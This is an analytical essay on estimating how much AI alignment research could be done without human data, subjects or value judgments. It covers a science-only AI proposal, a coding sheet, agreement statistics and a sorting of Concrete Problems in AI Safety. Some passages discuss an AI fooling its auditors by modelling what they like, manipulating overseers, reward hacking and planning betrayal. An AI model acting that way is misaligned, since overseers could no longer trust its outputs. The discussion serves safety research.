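# Estimating what share of AI alignment research can be formalized

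## What the estimate measures and why it matters

AI alignment research is technical work meant to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, and to verify that they do. Most of it belongs to research agendas, which are lines of work that span several papers or groups and share a method or an aim. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) set out an early agenda of five problems. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) lists them as negative side effects, reward hacking (scoring well on an objective in a way nobody wanted), scalable oversight (supervising systems on work that people struggle to judge), safe exploration, and robustness when conditions differ from those in training.

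Some alignment research depends heavily on information about people, and some needs hardly any. A team training a chatbot to be helpful needs records of what people find helpful, but a mathematician doesn't need them to work out how long a proof two programs must search for before each can prove that the other will cooperate. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, poses a version of this proof problem to recruit mathematicians to the field. He calls preventing harm from AI "in part" a mathematical problem, and leaves the questions of what AI ought to do, and who decides, to philosophy, ethics, economics and politics.

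The estimate measures the share of alignment research that someone could state and check without human data, human subjects or a value judgment. Human data are existing records of people, such as text, preference labels or behaviour logs. Human subjects are people whom researchers must newly observe, survey or experiment on. A value judgment is a decision about which outcomes are acceptable or desirable, where neither proof nor measurement settles the question. Many items are borderline, so the figure depends a good deal on the rule used to classify them.

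### The science-only AI

The share matters mainly because of a proposal to build a science-only AI, which its developers would train on mathematics, science and engineering and keep from learning about people. Such an AI would have no human models. A human model is any part of an AI system that represents what people want, approve of, think or do.

Hubinger (2020) calls this "STEM AI" in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. The developers give the model only abstract technical problems and use transparency tools (methods for inspecting a network's internals) to make sure it isn't reasoning about anything outside its sandbox. This is attractive because a system without a detailed model of human behaviour would be much worse at tricking people.

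Hubinger judges each of his eleven proposals on four criteria. Outer alignment is whether people would like a model that optimized the training objective. Inner alignment is whether training produces a model that is trying to optimize that objective. The other two criteria, both about competitiveness, are whether a leading team could train the system this way without losing its lead and whether the finished system would do the jobs people want advanced AI for.

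STEM AI does unevenly on these criteria. Hubinger expects the best possible STEM AIs to acquire instrumental goals that put them at odds with humans, so safety depends on the inner safeguards, and a model that considers only its sandbox could still build other models that consider more. He is more positive about its usefulness, since protein folding or nanotechnology alone could bring enormous economic gains. But he thinks STEM AI is a poor choice if people want their first advanced AI to help align their second. He writes that it alone among the eleven proposals "can't be used to do alignment work", because its safety comes from not thinking about humans at all, including how to align AIs with them. The world would get technology that makes advanced AI easier to build, but no better idea of how to align it. He allows that developers might aim the system at something like whole-brain emulation,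 which could help with alignment indirectly, but he is unsure that this would work.

The goal of alignment refers to humans, but some alignment research, such as the problem about proof lengths, doesn't require thinking about them. Hubinger's sentence, taken literally, implies a share of zero, so it seems too quick. Nobody can tell by reflection alone whether such problems are rare or number in the hundreds. The decision depends on whether a science-only AI could do enough alignment work to justify its limits.

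What counts as "enough" might depend on how much the research would speed up. Suppose a science-only AI could instantly do a share *f* of the work, measured in researcher time, while people did the rest at today's pace. Research would then speed up by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *f*). A share of one third would refute Hubinger's "can't" but give a speed-up of only 1.5. A share of one half would give 2, and a speed-up of 10 would require nine tenths. These figures are upper limits, and they rest on the strong assumption that the share of problems on a list equals the share of the work.

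### An early sorting

Hubinger cites an earlier, rough sorting of the field by its dependence on human models. In 2019, Kumar at DeepMind and Garrabrant at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *Thoughts on Human Models*, a post on designs for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The post lists five approaches that usually include human modelling in their basic setup, and five kinds of existing work that don't rely on it.

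| Approach | What it involves | Relies on human modelling, per Kumar and Garrabrant |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated amplification | A person answers questions with a model's help; the model learns to imitate the pair; repeat | Yes |
| Debate | Two copies of a model argue in front of a human judge | Yes |
| Recursive reward modelling | A model learns a reward from human feedback, with earlier models helping the human evaluate | Yes |
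| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | A machine infers a goal that only its human partner knows | Yes |
| Value learning | A machine learns what people value from what they say and do | Yes |
| Safe interruptibility | An agent does not learn to resist or avoid interruption | No |
| Impact measures | A penalty discourages side effects | No |
| Formally specified systems, such as some tool AIs | Engineers write down precisely what the system should do | No |
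| Oracles | A system only answers questions | No, for some versions |
| Containment | Engineers box the system in | No |

The table lists the two authors' examples, so its even split is not an estimate of how research was divided. Their own description of where the effort went suggests that much less than half of the work in 2019 avoided human models. Engineering-focused research, by which they mean work with a concrete approach and next steps for trying it out, took place almost entirely in a human-modelling context. The work that avoided human models tended to be theory, such as MIRI's research on the foundations of agency.

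They also note that some technical results from the first group might carry over if a purely algorithmic source of feedback replaced the human one. In debate, for example, proving which questions a limited judge can settle by listening to two debaters is mathematics, but testing whether people judge debates well requires human subjects. So debate can't be given a single label, and neither can most sizable agendas.

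### Why avoid human models at all

If human models were harmless, nobody would care whether alignment research could do without them. Kumar and Garrabrant's main worry is about audits. They imagine an AGI that designs a mass transit system for a new city. Its developers run it on fake city data, and the designs look reasonable. How much should that reassure them? Write *G* for a design that is good and *L* for one that looks good to the auditors. By Bayes' rule,

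P(*G* | *L*) = P(*L* | *G*) P(*G*) / [P(*L* | *G*) P(*G*) + P(*L* | not *G*) P(not *G*)].

A human model can raise P(*L* | not *G*), the rate at which bad designs pass inspection, because the system knows what its inspectors like. In an invented example, half of all designs are good, and 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones pass. A design that passes is then good with probability 0.9. If the system's knowledge of its inspectors raises the 10% to 60%, that probability falls to 0.6. Kumar and Garrabrant make the same point without numbers, using the analogy of a student who studies past tests instead of the material. They acknowledge that the problem remains without human models. Developers who keep rejecting odd designs and debugging the system also select for designs that fool them, but that pressure is weaker.

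The second worry is bugs. If a coding error makes a system optimize the wrong thing without limit, puzzle solving would be a better target than the opposite of human preferences. A system with a good psychological model of its overseers is also close in design to one that manipulates them. And a system that accurately encodes human values and cares about satisfying them gives other actors something to threaten. Kumar and Garrabrant add two more speculative concerns: a detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer, and a system built to predict people might end up containing agents with their own aims. They think human modelling makes such agents only slightly more likely.

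Their caveats matter as much for the estimate as their arguments do. One is that tasks leak information about people. A transit system is for human passengers, and even an abstract puzzle contains clues about whoever set it. The same is true of alignment research, where the problem may be worse. Much current work studies language models, which developers train on human text, so anyone who gives such a model to a science-only AI for inspection is also giving it a compressed record of human writing, even if the question about the model doesn't mention people.

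Another caveat is that some human-free methods are most useful in systems that model humans anyway. Impact measures, for example, are mainly useful for agents that act directly in the real world, and such agents probably need to model people. This is a problem for designing a complete AGI without human models. It is less of a problem for a science-only AI, which could develop an impact measure for engineers to install in another system.

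Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who was later at DeepMind, accepted much of the reasoning but rejected the conclusion because he thought systems without human models would be less competitive. He pictured the space of everything an AI system might do or aim at, with each bit of information about what people want cutting that space in half. He argued that the most useful systems are the ones that get the most bits and interpret them correctly, but a system with that many bits understands people very well, which brings back the problems Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to avoid. A system with fewer bits is limited in how well it can perform. Avoiding human models therefore helps only if nobody builds the more useful kind first, which would take strong global coordination or a single developer with a sudden and very large lead. Shah also thought that most of the human-free approaches in the table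 look human-free only because their proponents argue for their safety and leave usefulness aside.

AI development has since gone as Shah expected. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes the researcher Garriga-Alonso as saying that models trained on human data understand human values "fairly innately". Anthropic's written constitution for its Claude models relies on this, since a model must already grasp words like "helpful" and "harmless" for the document to guide it. A science-only AI would give up that understanding. A high share would make this a smaller loss, but it wouldn't answer Shah's point about who builds what first.

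Garrabrant and Shah discussed the disagreement again in a conversation published in 2021. Shah came to agree that feedback on how a system reasons, rather than on its results, carries a good deal of information about people even when the task is physics. So the more closely developers oversee a science-only AI's reasoning, the more information about people they give it. A listener then asked where reasoning about decision theory belongs. Garrabrant found reasoning about agents in general "already scary", though less so than reasoning about humans. Shah said that anyone who wants to exclude the kinds of thinking a system could use to plan a betrayal should probably exclude reasoning about agents in general too. But Kumar and Garrabrant had found much of the human-free safety work in the theory of agents, so a cautious developer might forbid a science-only AI to work on some of the problems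 that a count of human-free research would treat as suitable for it.

### What others have counted

Web and preprint searches, most recently in October 2026, found no published percentage for the share of AI alignment research that can be formalized. Any estimate has to come from newly classifying the research items, with help from earlier work that counted or sorted related material.

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) is the largest of the related counts. It reviews 383 papers, mostly peer-reviewed, from a search that closed in November 2023, and gives each one keywords, including "theoretical" for purely theoretical contributions. That tag is not equivalent to "formalizable without people", because a purely theoretical paper can prove theorems about learning from human feedback. The sample also represents alignment research poorly. Its biggest group of papers deals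 with noise and outliers in data, which many alignment researchers would put outside their field, and it leaves out most preprints and all the forum posts where much alignment work first appears.

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) is closer to the human end. It annotates 94 papers on value alignment for their implicit theory of values and describes researchers replacing human annotators with synthetic data and language models that act as judges. This appears to reduce the need for human data, but the judges learned from human text, so the research still depends on people indirectly. The best precedent for the method is *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which registered a protocol for at least 30 alignment papers in four sub-areas, with yes-or-no markers and double coding. The markers cover research norms such as independent verification (absent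 from every paper in the pilot), and none of the named markers concerns dependence on people.

Other writers have sorted alignment research by how well people can check it. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, separates work that researchers can test empirically or check with formal methods from the rest, which he calls "conceptual", and hopes that automating the first kind will help with the second. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, argues that the main bottleneck comes earlier, in turning a fuzzy concern into a precise question and choosing which questions matter. If he is right, a list of problems already in precise form omits the part of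 the work that most needs people, and a share computed from it will be too high.

None of these sortings gives the share directly, because whether work can be checked is separate from whether it depends on information about people. Researchers can check how well a reward model predicts held-out preference labels, but those labels are human data. Defining what it means for a program to have a goal requires no data about people, but there is no agreed test for a right answer. Trials of AI agents on research tasks give some evidence about whether work can be checked, and less about whether the agents could have done it without what they know about people.

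People also disagree about the denominator, which is what counts as alignment research. Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett titled a post *PSA: Almost nobody is directly working on superintelligent alignment*. A reply that counts scalable supervision, interpretability, red teaming and more as direct alignment work puts the number at probably a few hundred people. Counting only methods that would scale to superintelligence would change the share that can be formalized, perhaps by a lot, and it isn't obvious in which direction. Any estimate also needs a date, because the field changes. Introducing a review of live alignment agendas that preceded the 2025 survey of the field, Gavin Leech wrote that the agendas had "changed completely" in the five years since he began.

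## Deciding what counts as formalizable

Two people who agree on a list of research items and a date can still estimate very different shares, because "formalizable" can mean three things: that someone can state the problem mathematically, that a machine can check an answer, or that the work doesn't depend on any facts about people. Levine's problem about cooperating programs meets all three definitions, but much of the field meets only one or two.

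### Where the properties come apart

An assistance game, the setting of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, gives a human and a machine the same payoff, which depends on a goal that only the human knows at the start. The definition is purely mathematical, and a proof assistant (a program that checks every step of a proof) could in principle confirm theorems about it. But the machine can't infer the human's goal from the human's actions without an assumption about how people choose. A common one is that people usually pick the better option and that serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones. Only records of people, or experiments on them, can show whether that is true, so the problem is formal but also depends on facts about people.

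Experiments on small networks can use exactly defined data and still produce evidence rather than proof. Suppose a researcher trains a network to add two numbers modulo 113, as on a clock with 113 hours. A few lines of code generate all 12,769 pairs of inputs, with no human-written or human-labeled data. The researcher can run the network on every pair to establish exactly how often it gets the sum right. But they also want to know which algorithm the weights carry out. To test an explanation, they remove or alter part of the network and see whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. Enough successful tests can make the explanation convincing, but they don't prove it mathematically.

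In software verification, a proof assistant can mechanically check that a program meets a formal specification, but someone has to write the specification. If the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. This is easy to fix by also requiring the output to contain exactly the items that went in. It is harder to specify that an AI agent must avoid harmful side effects, because someone has to decide which effects are harmful.

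In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant write that explicit specifications usually leave out something people care about, and that they find it hard to see how anyone could automate the step from a vague task to a correct specification without modelling humans. Anyone who wants to avoid human models therefore needs people, or systems that don't model people, to turn useful tasks into well-specified ones that don't depend on humans. A science-only AI might do the proofs very well, but somebody else would have to choose what it should prove.

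Interpreting a language model looks a lot like interpreting the modular addition network, and researchers often use the same tools for both, but the language model is trained on text that people wrote. Kumar and Garrabrant think that an AI trained in a procedurally generated virtual environment is much less likely to develop human models than one trained on text and video that people made. Researchers also need to know something about people to understand what they find in a language model. Without that knowledge, they couldn't recognize that a direction in the network responds to sarcasm.

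The coding sheet below has no question about mechanical checking, because work that a script can check, such as scoring a reward model on preference labels, may still depend on people. A proof assistant can in principle check a complete proof of any item that has a formal statement. Whether a task is crisp, meaning it has clear success criteria that experts agree on, matters more for how well AI systems do it than for whether it needs people.

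### The coding sheet

No published coding sheet covers the share of alignment research that can be formalized, so this one is new, and nobody has yet tested it on a large list. A coder reads each item as written and answers four yes-or-no questions about it.

| Question | Answer yes if |
|---|---|
| Human data | The work needs existing records of people, such as text, preference labels or behaviour logs, including records that reach it through a trained model |
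| Human subjects | Researchers must newly observe, survey or experiment on people |
| Value judgment | Someone must decide which outcomes are acceptable or desirable before the work can start or before a result counts as success |
| Formal statement | The item states or cites a mathematical claim or construction task that a proof, counterexample or construction would settle |

The order of decisions is:

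1. Decide whether the item is alignment research, using a definition written down beforehand.
2. If the item has parts that would get different answers, split it and record where each part came from.
3. Answer all four questions in the order of the table, and note the words in the item that support each answer.
4. If the answer on human data, human subjects or value judgment is yes, leave the item out of both counts.
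5. Otherwise put it in the broad count, and if it also has a formal statement, put it in the strict count too.

For a list of *N* items,

strict count = (items with no human data, no human subjects, no value judgment and a formal statement) / *N*,

broad count = (items with no human data, no human subjects and no value judgment) / *N*.

The strict count can't exceed the broad one. The gap between them consists of experiments, such as the one on modular addition, and conceptual problems that nobody has yet put into mathematics. Coders should answer all four questions even after a yes has ruled an item out, because the answers show why items are excluded. For example, better synthetic training data might later raise the share if most exclusions came from human data, but not if they came from value judgments.

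The definition chosen in the first step can affect the result more than the care taken in later steps. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Silva defined safety narrowly, as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and put the robustness of narrow models in a separate class. The 2025 *Mind the Gap!* survey had classified many of the same papers under a broader definition. Of the 1,882 papers it labelled as safety, Silva's scheme classified only 27% as safety, 31% as reliability and 32% as general machine learning. Agreement was much higher for ethics papers, at 81%. Silva attributes the difference over safety to the definitions, and two counts of human-free alignment research could differ for the same reason even if the coders made no mistakes.

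### Borderline cases

For work on assistance games, the coder replaces every person in the item with an arbitrary program and asks whether the question still has the same answer. A theorem that holds however an informed player behaves passes this test, so the item needs no human data. A theorem that assumes a particular rule for how people choose fails, because that assumption is a claim about people. The test builds on Kumar and Garrabrant's idea of replacing human feedback with an algorithm. The algorithm must be independent of people, so a language model that stands in for human annotators still counts as human data.

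Interpretability is the area whose treatment could affect the count most. The rule is to answer yes on human data whenever the work requires a model trained on human text, and to mark that answer as inherited. The answer is no if the item is about networks in general and a researcher could study it on a network like the one for modular addition. Some people will find this too strict, since the researcher may never look at the training text. They can use the mark to compute a second broad count that ignores inherited dependence. In Silva's collection, interpretability alone could make the two counts differ by up to 35 percentage points, because 761 of the 2,182 safety papers are mainly about it. Those 761 include studies of toy models, and how many of them require a language model is unknown.

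An item that asks for a proof that a given program meets a given specification needs no value judgment, but an item that asks which specification a system ought to meet does if the choice depends on which outcomes people should accept. Deciding which problem is interesting or which definition is useful doesn't count as a value judgment here, because every science requires such decisions and counting them would make the formalizable share of every science zero.

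Africa gives examples of items at an earlier stage. One is to say what it means for a model to align its successor, precisely enough to write pseudocode for a protocol. Another is to decide whether the "persona" of a language model is a dynamical attractor, a latent factor or a cluster in the space of the network's activations. He reports that three of five agendas his team was working on still lacked the right crisp questions. Neither item has a formal statement, and the answer should stay no even if a coder can think of one, since a formal version can miss the problem it came from. The item about successor models could still enter the broad count, but the one about personas couldn't, because it concerns language models.

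People paid to label outputs or attack a model count as human subjects on this sheet, even where an ethics board would not classify them that way. A science-only AI couldn't do that work without new information about people. Few papers will fail on this question alone. Silva found studies of people in 1.1% of safety papers and automated metrics in 94%. Some of the other 99% may still depend on people, since an automated metric can score a model against answers that people wrote.

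The test is whether the work needs information about people. Even abstract puzzles contain traces of people, so a rule against any such traces would exclude everything. Decision theory and other research on agents in general pass the test because they need no human data. A cautious developer might still keep these topics from a science-only AI for the reasons Shah gave, and coders can mark them so that anyone who shares his worry can subtract them.

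Some items will remain unclear. Saghi, Sabouri and Chattopadhyay (2026) had the same problem in *Are We Just Applying LLMs?*, which classified software engineering papers by how they engage with AI. They expected few papers to question the AI paradigm, so they put unclear papers in that category, which made their finding that it was small a conservative one. The equivalent here is to code unclear items as yes on human data, human subjects and value judgment, and as no on formal statement. Both counts will then tend to be low, which is the right direction for testing Hubinger's claim that a science-only AI can do no alignment work.

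Applied to the cases so far, the rules give these codes:

| Item | Human data | Human subjects | Value judgment | Formal statement | Counted in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound the proof lengths that let two programs cooperate | No | No | No | Yes | Strict and broad |
| Prove that a given program meets a given specification | No | No | No | Yes | Strict and broad |
| Find the algorithm in a modular addition network | No | No | No | No | Broad |
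| Infer a person's goal in an assistance game | Yes | No | No | Yes | Neither |
| Interpret the features of a language model | Yes (inherited) | No | No | No | Neither |
| Decide which side effects an AI agent must avoid | No | No | Yes | No | Neither |
| Test whether people judge debates well | No | Yes | No | No | Neither |

### Measuring agreement between coders

Two people who apply the sheet separately should get similar answers. The obvious measure is the share of items on which they agree, but it is too generous when most items get the same label. Two coders who nearly always said no would agree on most of a list without reading it. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

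κ = (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*),

where *a* is the observed agreement and *c* is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each coder says yes and no. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

In an invented example, two coders decide which of 74 problems belong in the strict count.

| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: yes | 10 | 8 | 18 |
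| First coder: no | 6 | 50 | 56 |
| Total | 16 | 58 | 74 |

They agree on 60 of the 74, so *a* = 60/74 = 0.81. By chance, both would say yes with probability (18/74) × (16/74) = 0.05 and both would say no with probability (56/74) × (58/74) = 0.59. That makes *c* about 0.65 and kappa about 0.47. On the scale that Silva uses, which Landis and Koch published in 1977, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are moderate, values from 0.61 to 0.80 are substantial, and anything above 0.80 is almost perfect. These coders' agreement is therefore only moderate, even though they gave the same answer 81% of the time.

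Silva had nearly the same problem with real data. Two language models judged whether safety or ethics was a main concern of each paper left after an initial screen. They agreed 85% of the time, but kappa was only 0.46, because 77% of those papers passed and the models would often have agreed by chance. Kappa can be too low in such cases, since it drops when one label dominates even if the coders rarely disagree. Gwet's AC1 is an alternative with the same form, but it estimates chance agreement as 2*m*(1 − *m*), where *m* is the average share of yes labels. It was 0.79 for Silva's models. In the invented example, *m* is 0.23 and AC1 is 0.71. The strict count will probably be low, so coders should expect this problem and publish the four cells of the table so that anyone can calculate either measure.

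In the table, the first coder's share is 18/74 (24%) and the second's is 16/74 (22%). The shares are close even though the coders disagree on 14 problems, because most of the disagreements cancel out. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) has a real example, in which a language model judged whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. It wrongly judged that 8 items existed and that 16 didn't, but these 24 errors moved the overall rate by only 4 percentage points. A share can therefore be about right even when many of the labels behind it are wrong. Such a share may be good enough for deciding whether a science-only AI is worth building, but deciding which problems to give it requires more accurate labels.

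When coders disagree because an item is ambiguous, there may be no right answer. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, propose reporting a range, from the result with every ambiguous item coded as no to the result with every one coded as yes. If all 14 disputed problems in the example are ambiguous, the strict count lies between 10/74 and 24/74, or 14% and 32%. Some disputes will turn out to be slips, and finding them narrows the range. But a tie-breaking rule alone shouldn't narrow it, because forcing unclear cases into one category can raise agreement while making the measurement worse. The cautious rule for ties on the sheet therefore gives the low end of the range, and the high end should be reported too.

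Better instructions can make coders agree much more. Nakamura and colleagues, three doctoral students in political science, coded 100 texts from each of 14 published studies without discussing hard cases. On one task their agreement was about 0.27, on a measure that corrects for chance much as kappa does. They rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions, explicit rules for inclusion and guidance on mixed cases, then coded the same texts again, and agreement rose to 0.64. They had seen the texts before, so part of the gain may be familiarity. The result still suggests that it is sensible for coders to try the sheet on a small sample, rewrite the rules that caused trouble and then freeze them before coding the full list. Measuring agreement on each question separately would show which rules need rewriting.

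### Correcting a share for coding errors

A coder can also be wrong in a consistent direction, and then the errors don't cancel. If someone knows how often the coder errs each way, they can correct the share. The coder's sensitivity, *Se*, is the probability of a yes when the right answer is yes. Specificity, *Sp*, is the probability of a no when the right answer is no. Let *p* be the true share and *q* the share the coder reports. Some of the reported yeses are correct and others are mistakes, so

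*q* = *Se* × *p* + (1 − *Sp*)(1 − *p*).

Solving for *p*, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) does in a different notation, gives

*p* = (*q* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) credits this formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. Suppose a coder reports a strict count of 0.20, with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. The corrected share is 0.10/0.70, or about 0.14. Specificity matters most when true cases are rare, so the correction lowers the count here even though the coder misses a fifth of the true cases. In a list of 100 items, about 14 qualify, and the coder finds about 11 of them. The coder also wrongly accepts a tenth of the other 86, which adds nearly 9 to the count.

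To estimate the two error rates, researchers need a calibration set, a sample of items with trusted labels. For alignment problems, the best available labels are probably those that several careful coders agree on after discussion. The set has to be large enough to estimate the error rates precisely. With 50 items whose correct label is no, an estimated specificity of 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.04. In the example, lowering specificity by that amount changes the corrected share from 0.14 to 0.09, and raising it changes the share to 0.19. In one of the datasets in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the specificity estimate was based on only three labels, and three of the four corrected shares were negative.

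The formula gives a negative share when *q* is less than 1 − *Sp*, meaning the coder reports fewer yeses than mistakes alone should produce. It is also unreliable when *Se* + *Sp* is close to 1. The coder's answers then carry little information, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the uncertainty can become very wide.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the correction more carefully. It estimates how often comments from different peer reviewers are similar, using a language model to classify 65,704 pairs of comments. On 164 pairs with known answers, the model recognized 61 of 70 similar pairs (a sensitivity of 0.871) and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones (a specificity of 0.968). The confidence interval comes from resampling both the papers and the error rates 10,000 times, so it reflects uncertainty about the classifier as well as about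 the sample. The method assumes that the error rates are the same across all the pairs. That assumption would be risky for alignment research, because a coder who does well on a list of mathematical problems may do much worse on a survey full of language-model experiments. Each kind of list therefore needs its own calibration set.

### Language models as coders

People can code a short list of papers by hand, but not tens of thousands, so much of the recent work of this kind uses language models. The results depend a good deal on what the model has to find in the text.

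Saghi and colleagues ran the closest test to the task here. They wrote a codebook for 4,790 papers from three software engineering conferences, froze it, and had a language model apply it to titles and abstracts. For each label, the model recorded supporting words, a reason and a level of confidence. Two people independently coded a sample, which left 88 AI papers with complete labels from both. For 22 categories of problem, kappa was 0.62 between the two people and 0.64 to 0.80 between the model and each person. For three ways of engaging with AI, it was 0.68 between the people and 0.59 to 0.68 between the model and each person. On a separate random sample of 350 cases that people had coded, the model's kappa was 0.72. The model agreed with each person about as well as the two people agreed with each other, at least when the codebook was settled and the answer was in the abstract.

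Nakamura and colleagues found much the same with 13 language models, using political texts instead of research papers. On the seven tasks where people agreed most, average human agreement was 0.61, and agreement between people and each model except the oldest ranged from 0.47 to 0.64. The models were also less accurate on texts that people disagreed about. On those seven tasks, they matched a third person about 89% of the time when two people agreed, but only 66% of the time when the two disagreed. So texts on which several models disagree are good candidates for human review.

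Agreement between models is weaker evidence that their labels are right. Saghi and colleagues had their model code 150 survey answers a second time, and it repeated 147 of its labels. They call this an optimistic measure of the model's self-consistency and say it isn't evidence of accuracy. Silva used a second model from another developer and had one of the paper's authors label 131 cases on which the two models disagreed. The author sided with the main model in 96 of them, or 73%. But on whether a paper belonged in the study, the author sided with the main model in only 12 of 30 cases, because it had kept too many papers. Nobody checked the cases where the models agreed, so any mistakes they shared went unnoticed.

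*Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä, 2026) reports less encouraging results from a benchmark in which models decided, from title and abstract, which papers belonged in a literature review. Models were scored by a correlation with the reviewers' decisions, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The average rose from 0.347 for seven older models to 0.365 for eight newer ones, and scores differed more between reviews than between models. The models agreed with one another at 0.83 on Gwet's AC1. The measures differ, but the contrast suggests that models can share a reading that the reviewers don't. Computing the overall decision from a model's answers on each criterion lowered performance only slightly. Asking a model the coding sheet's four questions separately and combining the answers by rule should therefore reduce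 performance little, and it shows which answers led to each label.

Relying on abstracts would make alignment research look less dependent on people than it is. *When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) used a language model to find research that used AI methods among 227 million scholarly works. People also coded 911 abstracts, each read by three of five coders. Compared with the labels the coders agreed on, the model performed well, finding 96% of the abstracts that used AI methods, and 83% of those it picked out were correct. But for about 348,000 articles in the journal *PLOS One*, the share using AI was 2.1% based on abstracts and 7.6% based on full texts. The full-text labels were not checked for false positives, so some of the gap may be error. Abstracts also tend to leave out the use of human data, since preference labels and text corpora usually appear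 in the methods section. Short entries in a list of open problems could leave it out too.

Models also seem to be worse at extracting a paper's findings than its citation details. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025) reports that a model extracted citation details with 83% or 100% accuracy, depending on its instructions, but key findings with only 10% or 16%. This was a single review, and later models may do better. Still, deciding whether a project needs a value judgment requires understanding its purpose, which is closer to extracting a finding than to copying a citation. An attempt to cluster alignment papers automatically for the 2025 survey of the field also failed.

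The choice of model and prompt can also introduce bias. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 social science annotation tasks with 18 models and used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. The best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses, and small models for about half. By choosing among the models and a few rewordings of the prompt, someone could have produced a false positive for 94% of the hypotheses with no true effect. Someone who hopes for a high share of formalizable research could likewise keep trying prompts until one produces it, so the model and prompt should be fixed before anyone sees the result. However, a simple share is less fragile than a test of statistical significance, and the models in the study are now old. The study also found that 100 human labels used alone kept false positives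 to around 10%, compared with 30–40% for uncorrected mixtures of human and model labels.

There is little reason to rely on a model for a list the size of the invented one. Coders in a pilot by Castro-Torres and colleagues took between half a minute and a little over a minute per abstract. Alignment problems need more thought, but even at ten minutes each, one person could code all 74 in about twelve hours. Two people should do this independently, and a few language models can then code the same list to flag items that both people may have read too quickly. For a collection of thousands of papers, a model has to do most of the coding. It should read full texts where possible, and people should label a random sample large enough to estimate the model's sensitivity and specificity.

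## Sorting published lists of open problems

Published problem lists are easy to sort because researchers have already divided the field into items, and one person can sort a list in an afternoon. But researchers write these lists to attract certain colleagues or plan an institute's work, not to sample alignment research, and they choose problems accordingly. The share computed from a list therefore depends a good deal on the list's purpose.

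### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

Amodei, Olah and colleagues wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) for machine learning researchers. They wanted problems that were ready for experiments and relevant to the most advanced systems of the time. They covered only accidents, in which a designer has an objective in mind but the system does something harmful and unexpected. They set aside the related topics of privacy, fairness, security, abuse, policy and transparency. By transparency they meant understanding what complicated systems are doing, so their list omits interpretability, the main subject of about a third of the safety papers that Silva later counted.

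"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts its five problems by what goes wrong. With side effects and reward hacking, the designer has written down the wrong objective. With scalable oversight, the designer knows the right objective, or can evaluate it by asking a person, but evaluating it often is impractical. With safe exploration and distributional shift, the objective is right and the problem comes from how the system learns.

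This suggests the hypothesis that the coding depends on whether the true objective is given. If it is, a researcher can pose all five problems without involving people. If finding the objective is part of the problem, a researcher can do so for at most two of them, safe exploration and distributional shift. In the test below, *R*\* is the true objective and *R* is the reward the agent gets in training.

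| Problem | The problem when *R*\* is supplied | Where people come in when *R*\* is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | *R* ignores changes that *R*\* penalizes; avoid them anyway | Someone decides which changes are bad |
| Reward hacking | Some behaviour scores high on *R* and low on *R*\*; prevent it | *R*\* is whatever the designer really meant |
| Scalable oversight | The agent sees *R*\* only occasionally; learn nearly as fast as if it always did | A person makes the occasional evaluations |
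| Safe exploration | *R*\* includes rare, very large losses; learn without incurring them | Someone says what counts as a catastrophe |
| Distributional shift | Train on one distribution and do well on another, or detect failure | Someone may have to set the acceptable error |

For side effects, Amodei and colleagues propose a toy room in which an agent has to move a block past many vases. The vases' positions change in each episode, and nobody tells the agent to avoid them. The experimenter has decided that broken vases are bad, so the experiment needs no information about people. One possible method is to penalize the agent's impact. The simplest penalty is based on the distance between the room's current state and its initial state, but it would also make the agent resist changes caused by other agents or nature. A better version compares the outcome of the agent's plan with what would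 have happened if the agent had done nothing. Even this comparison depends on how the designer represents the state, since a spinning fan can count as constant or as constantly changing.

Amodei and colleagues also consider penalizing empowerment, the maximum mutual information between an agent's possible actions and the states that could follow. An agent with *n* possible actions has at most log₂ *n* bits of empowerment. A button that cuts power to a million houses therefore adds only one bit, while a bystander who writes down everything the agent does gives the agent the maximum. They conclude that the measure wouldn't work as it stands. These counterexamples are convincing because readers already know that a blackout matters more than some notes. Showing that a measure is wrong can therefore require human judgment even when the measure doesn't refer to people.

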